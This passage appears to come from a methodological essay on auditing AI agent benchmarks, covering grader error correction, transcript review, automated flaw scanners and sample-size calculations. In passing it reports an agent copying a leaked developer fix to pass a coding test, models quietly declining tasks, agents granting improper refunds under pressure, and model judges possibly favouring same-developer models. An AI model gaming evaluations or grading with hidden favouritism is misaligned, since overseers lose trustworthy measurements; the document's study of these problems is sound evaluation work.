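All these methods treat the human grade as the truth. If people wrongly grade 5% of true successes and 5% of true failures, the grader in the example appears to have a sensitivity of about 0.88 and a specificity of about 0.75, because some human mistakes count against it. The corrected rate is 59%, the same rate people would have reported if they had graded everything, so it still includes the effect of their errors.

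Annotators often disagree about how to grade an agent's attempt, as Rosset and colleagues' two annotators did on browsing tasks. Dropping the disputed attempts from the sample makes the grader look more accurate than it is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on items classed as ambiguous, which accounted for 359 of their 406 errors.

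When human graders disagree about an attempt that has a correct grade, a senior reviewer can settle the dispute under a rule written in advance, ideally without seeing the automated grade. When they disagree because the task has more than one reasonable reading, the evaluator can calculate the pass rate twice, counting disputed attempts first as failures and then as successes. If graders agree on 110 successes and 70 failures but dispute another 20 attempts, the human pass rate lies between 55% and 65%. Grading more attempts would not narrow that range, because it comes from disagreement over what counts as success, not from chance. Lee and colleagues suggest defining the target in such cases as a distribution of human judgments.

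Another approach needs no human labels but requires at least three graders. If three graders make mistakes independently and each is better than chance, the pattern of agreement between them is enough to calculate the success rate and each grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. However, model judges often make the same mistakes, especially when they run on the same underlying model. When Ameur and colleagues made the mistakes of three simulated judges more alike, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while human grades for a random 10% of attempts kept it below 1 point. The method also can't settle a dispute about what the task required, since all three judges may consistently apply an interpretation that the user would reject.

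### What to report

A corrected score needs enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation. For the example, an evaluator could write: "The grader passed 62% of 1,000 attempts. Two people who did not see its verdicts graded a further 200 attempts, drawn at random from the same agent's work on the same tasks. The grader passed 108 of the 120 attempts they judged successful (sensitivity 0.90) and failed 64 of the 80 they judged failures (specificity 0.80). The corrected success rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 68% that allows for chance in both samples."

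The evaluator should also say how the two people resolved disagreements, and whether any error rates came from a different agent. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent in a comparison, with an interval for the difference. If J is low or differs clearly between the agents, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable number.

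## Auditing grades after the agents have run

Suppose the flight-search tool times out whenever the booking agent looks for flights on 20 May. The agent apologises and stops, the database contains no reservation, and the grader records a failure. The designer's control cases didn't reveal the problem because the tool was working when the designer ran them. A reader of the transcript can see the repeated timeout messages that made the agent stop.

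### What the final result leaves out

Reading a transcript can change how an evaluator interprets a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard scaffold lacked. Refusals can also look like inability. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcript review, one model used the submission tool to decline about 30% of tasks. Other refusals are harder to spot because the model ends the attempt abruptly or stops working on the task without explanation.

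If a model declines 30 of 100 tasks and passes 42 of the other 70, it scores 42% overall but 60% on the tasks it attempted. A company that wants to use the model needs the overall score, while someone testing for dangerous abilities needs the score on attempted tasks, since users may find ways around the refusals.

Passes can be misleading too. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the developers' later fix and copied it, including its comments. The patch was correct, so it passed the tests, and no check of the finished code could have detected that the answer was leaked. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* classes this as a leaked answer.

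Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a credible agent evaluation needs transcript analysis, though they don't claim it is sufficient. They argue that better benchmarks wouldn't remove this need, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. The tests of graders on constructed cases support this argument, since those graders did worse on real attempts than on faults their designers had planted.

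Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that evaluators need transcripts to judge whether the agent would still succeed with a different scaffold or environment. This is their response to another objection, that a success should count however the agent achieved it.

A more practical objection is that reading transcripts at scale requires model judges and elaborate rubrics, which have the same problems as the grading they are meant to check, and that it costs money that could pay for more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that a judge reads the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent processes its context again at every step. Their argument about cost is convincing, but tests of automated readers show that whether the reading is easy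 enough depends on the flaw.

### From a sample to a corrected score

An audit starts with a sample of both passing and failing transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first what they want to learn, because this determines how much proof they need. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, so the search should miss as little as possible. Correcting a pass rate requires estimates of both false passes and false fails.

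Auditors need transcripts that contain the full instructions, the results of every tool call and the grader's decision. Without the instructions, for example, they can't tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one. They can read the transcripts themselves or use a scanner, which is a language model with a rubric for one kind of flaw. If they use a scanner, they should check the suspected flaws themselves and test the rubric on transcripts that weren't used to write it.

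The next step depends on where the flaw is. If the grader accepted "54.04" but rejected "$54.04", the evaluator can correct the rule and regrade the saved attempts. If the search tool was broken or the instructions were ambiguous, the agents might have acted differently with a sound task, so the evaluator has to repair the task and rerun the agents. Dropping the task takes less work but changes what the benchmark measures. In each case, the evaluator should publish the original and corrected scores and list the affected tasks, so that readers can separate the effect of the correction from any change in the agents.

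### Success on all five attempts

Kirgis and colleagues followed most of these steps in a study of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of five attempts at a task. The general formula is

pass^k = (1/T) · Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, cᵢ is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent passes eight of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only passes, so the task contributes 0.22. With exactly five attempts, a task contributes 1 if they all passed and 0 otherwise.

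This measure suits customer service, where an airline, for example, needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. It also magnifies the effect of false fails. If a grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^5 of only 59% (0.9⁵).

To find flawed tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read transcripts alongside the policy and the expected answer, and people checked every task. In one of the 25 tasks they rejected, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. In another, the reservation and the flight database had different dates.

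Dropping those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure was 48% below the corrected one. The two averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the rejected tasks. Nearly impossible tasks would produce a rate that low, but so would hard, fair ones, so the result depends on the manual check. Amazon's separate audit agreed with that check on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is good support but also shows that two careful teams can disagree about nearly a fifth of a benchmark.

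The transcripts also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar pass^5 scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline whose customers often argue would have reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Scanning for four flaws

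The scanner study, published in July 2026, tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find flaws in transcripts from five benchmarks. The models looked for answers leaked to the agent, tool failures, answers an agent could guess, and ambiguous answer formats. Each scanner graded a transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affected the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. People reviewed 742 test transcripts, including many the scanners had not flagged. The percentages below are weighted to represent all the transcripts scanned.

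| Flaw | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by either | Flags from either that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Tool failures | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |
| Guessable answers | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Ambiguous formats | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |

These estimates are rough. People confirmed only 10 tool failures, for example, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% estimate runs from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have led them to overlook flaws that the scanners missed.

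CORE-Bench had the widest range of confirmed flaws. One task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot, but GPT-5.4 copied the labels from the plotting code. Other agents guessed typical answers, such as a p-value of "<0.05". In SWE-bench Verified, some tests had unstated requirements, and some issue descriptions contained the developers' fix word for word. KernelBench had conflicting instructions, but reviewers considered this only a potential flaw.

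The scanners often raised false alarms because they misinterpreted the benchmark. They flagged nearly every CVE-Bench attempt for leaked answers, although an attack on a website is meant to find hidden information. CVE-Bench did have a real problem, which was that it set vague goals such as modifying a database "as much as possible". On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 flagged a simulated customer's ordinary reply as a leak because it gave an order number. A person who knows the benchmark can dismiss these false alarms quickly, but an evaluator who counted them as flaws would badly overstate the problem.

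### How many transcripts to read

An auditor who finds no flaws may simply have read too few transcripts. If a share r of transcripts contains a flaw and the reader catches a share s of flaws, the chance that one transcript leads to a confirmed flaw is r·s. The chance of finding none in n independent transcripts is (1 − r·s)ⁿ. To rule out a 5% flaw rate with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 0.05:

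(1 − 0.05·s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05·s)

The table gives the smallest n for several readers, and for a flaw rate half as high.

| Share of flaws the reader catches | Transcripts to rule out a 5% rate | Transcripts to rule out a 2.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 119 |
| 80% | 74 | 149 |
| 50% | 119 | 239 |
| 17% | 351 | 704 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis* assumes that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners catch half, and rounds the requirements for a 5% rate to 75 and 120. Its figures for a 2.5% rate, 99 and 199, correspond to a 3% rate. The last row uses Sonnet 4.6's measured rate for tool failures and shows how much an optimistic assumption about the scanner matters.

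The calculation assumes that a person checks each flag, so that false alarms don't count. It also assumes that the transcripts are independent, but several attempts at the same task are not. Seventy-five transcripts from 15 tasks could easily miss a flaw that affects 5% of tasks, because the sample might not include any of the affected tasks. An auditor who wants to rule out flawed tasks should therefore spread the sample over as many tasks as possible.

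Measuring the share of flaws the scanner catches takes much more work than using it. A usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed flaws, and if one transcript in ten has a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

### Reading the task as well as the attempt

Some flaws are visible in a task's files, so a model can look for them before any agent runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which gives a coding agent each task's instructions, environment and grading code. The coding agent judges whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce something the grader would accept. It records a major issue if missing, contradictory or misleading information would prevent this.

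Across 168 benchmarks, the tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. People who checked 56 of the major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Some of the findings are therefore false alarms, but the tool also misses flaws. An audit that could read transcripts identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed.

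Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without transcripts on eight benchmarks. With transcripts, the auditor found major issues in 8.5% more tasks on average. Only about half of the major issues it found with transcripts were also major issues in the audit without them. The rest included changes in the environment and agents finding leaked information, which an auditor could not see from the task files alone. Some issues were major only in the audit without transcripts, since an auditor reading the files could spot weaknesses that no agent had run into.

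A simpler method, BenchGuard, puts the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings into one prompt and asks a model to find contradictions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BenchGuard found 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified one data file but the reference solution used another. Another task required agents to give drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grader searched for the drugs' names. Several rounds of expert review had missed both flaws.

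On a second benchmark, BIXBench, experts had separately revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues exactly, compared with 13 for the best single model, and the audit cost $14.38. This is a better test than the 12 confirmed flaws because BenchGuard was not used to select the issues. The $14.38 does not cover the time needed to review the 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or harmless, though reviewing all the findings that matched no known issue took less than an hour.

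### Better agents make wrong answer keys easier to see

Wrong answer keys, like CORE-Bench's strict grading, lower a weak agent's score only slightly, and the false failures are hard to find among its real ones. Suppose 5% of tasks have keys that reject every correct answer, and an agent is equally likely to solve every task. An agent that truly solves 20% of tasks will have about 81 recorded failures in 100 attempts, only one of them false. An agent that solves 95% will have about 10, roughly half of them false. Reading failures is therefore most productive when agents score close to the top of a benchmark.

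An agent's work can also help an auditor notice an error. When Tu and colleagues added agents' programs to the files from ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 identified 10 of the 12 confirmed flaws instead of 7. Their prompt told the model to treat the program as one plausible reading of the task, not as the truth. This precaution is needed because an agent that confidently disagrees with the key may be wrong. On BIXBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 exact matches to 8 when it also had summaries of the agents' work.

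You, Ke and colleagues (2026) made transcript review part of building *FrontierPhysics*, a benchmark of 56 tasks drawn from physicists' own research. Each task asks an agent for numerical results and a scientific paper. Before a task was accepted, its author had to run leading agents on it at least three times, and a physicist in a related field checked the transcripts for possible false passes and false fails. Common problems included ambiguous instructions and numerical tolerances that caused agents using a correct physical model to fail.

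Physicists also examined all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra after the main run. No model configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, and a reader could not tell from the scores alone how much of the difficulty came from the physics and how much from the grading. You and colleagues attribute the agents' failures mainly to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition.

### Why repaired scores tend to rise

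Auditing only failures can make a score less accurate. The agent in the earlier example had a true success rate of 60% but an observed rate of 62%, because 100 attempts included 8 false passes and 6 false fails. An auditor who reads every failure and corrects every mistake will raise the score to 68%, increasing the error from 2 points to 8. Auditing the passes as well would bring the score to 60%.

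The rubric in Kirgis and colleagues' τ-bench study begins with an instruction to stop if the attempt was not marked as a failure. It therefore could not detect undeserved passes, such as those τ-bench gives to an agent that does nothing. The rise to 40.0% is good evidence that the original grading was too harsh on some tasks, but the corrected figure may still include undeserved passes.

Dropping flagged tasks can push scores up in another way. If an agent passes a share S of all tasks and a share a of the flagged ones, and the auditor flags a share f, the new score is

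(S − f·a) / (1 − f)

Dropping flagged tasks raises an agent's score whenever the agent scored lower on those tasks than on the full benchmark, whether it failed them because they were broken or because they were hard. Wang and colleagues found that dropping flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks they tested. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading agents rose from 79.2% to 84.1% without the tasks that had major issues, and to 90.8% without those that had any issue. Some lower-ranked agents moved by as many as eight places, though their scores were only a few points apart.

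Wang and colleagues checked whether their auditor was simply flagging tasks that agents had failed. It also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, which counts against this, but it could still be more likely to flag failed tasks. Having people regrade the flagged attempts would be a stronger test, because it would show how many of the failures were grading errors.

Repairing a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. Tests designed to catch wrong patches lowered the scores of SWE-bench's leading agents. Tu and colleagues report that scores moved in both directions after ScienceAgentBench's team repaired flaws that BenchGuard had flagged. This is weak evidence that the effects were balanced, because success rates rose in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and the only fall was on a different measure.

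### When models audit models

Using several models helps only if they miss different things. In the scanner study, GPT-5.4 missed 30% of leaked answers and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. If their misses had been unrelated, the two models would have missed the same answer about 17% of the time, but they did so 25% of the time. For ambiguous formats, their misses looked unrelated, and using both models helped much more. The intervals are too wide to show how general this pattern is.

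Models can share false alarms as well. On the τ-bench airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 12 tasks that people considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9. Based on the published counts, both models flagged at least six of the same sound tasks, compared with about four expected by chance. An evaluator who treated agreement between the two models as confirmation would have dropped several sound tasks.

Among BenchGuard's five auditors, only GPT-5.4 flagged that some of BIXBench's model judges might favor one method of solving a task too strongly. All five missed an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio" in one question, which the experts had caught. But all five detected that a reference solution silently left out two samples, which the experts' revisions did not address. The experts and the models thus missed partly different problems, which is a stronger reason to combine them than the low price of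 automated auditing.

A model used as a judge may also grade models from the same developer too leniently. FrontierPhysics used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge every attempt, including those by other OpenAI models. When You and colleagues regraded attempts from an early round with Claude Opus 5.5, almost all the decisions on GPT-6 Astra stayed the same, which is some reassurance that the original judge wasn't favoring it. But Opus 5.5 was more lenient on attempts by Claude models.

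To find flaws that all the models overlook, people need to read a random sample of the transcripts that no model flagged, including those graded as passes, without seeing the models' verdicts. If 5% of those transcripts are flawed and readers catch 80% of flaws, a sample of 74 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one.
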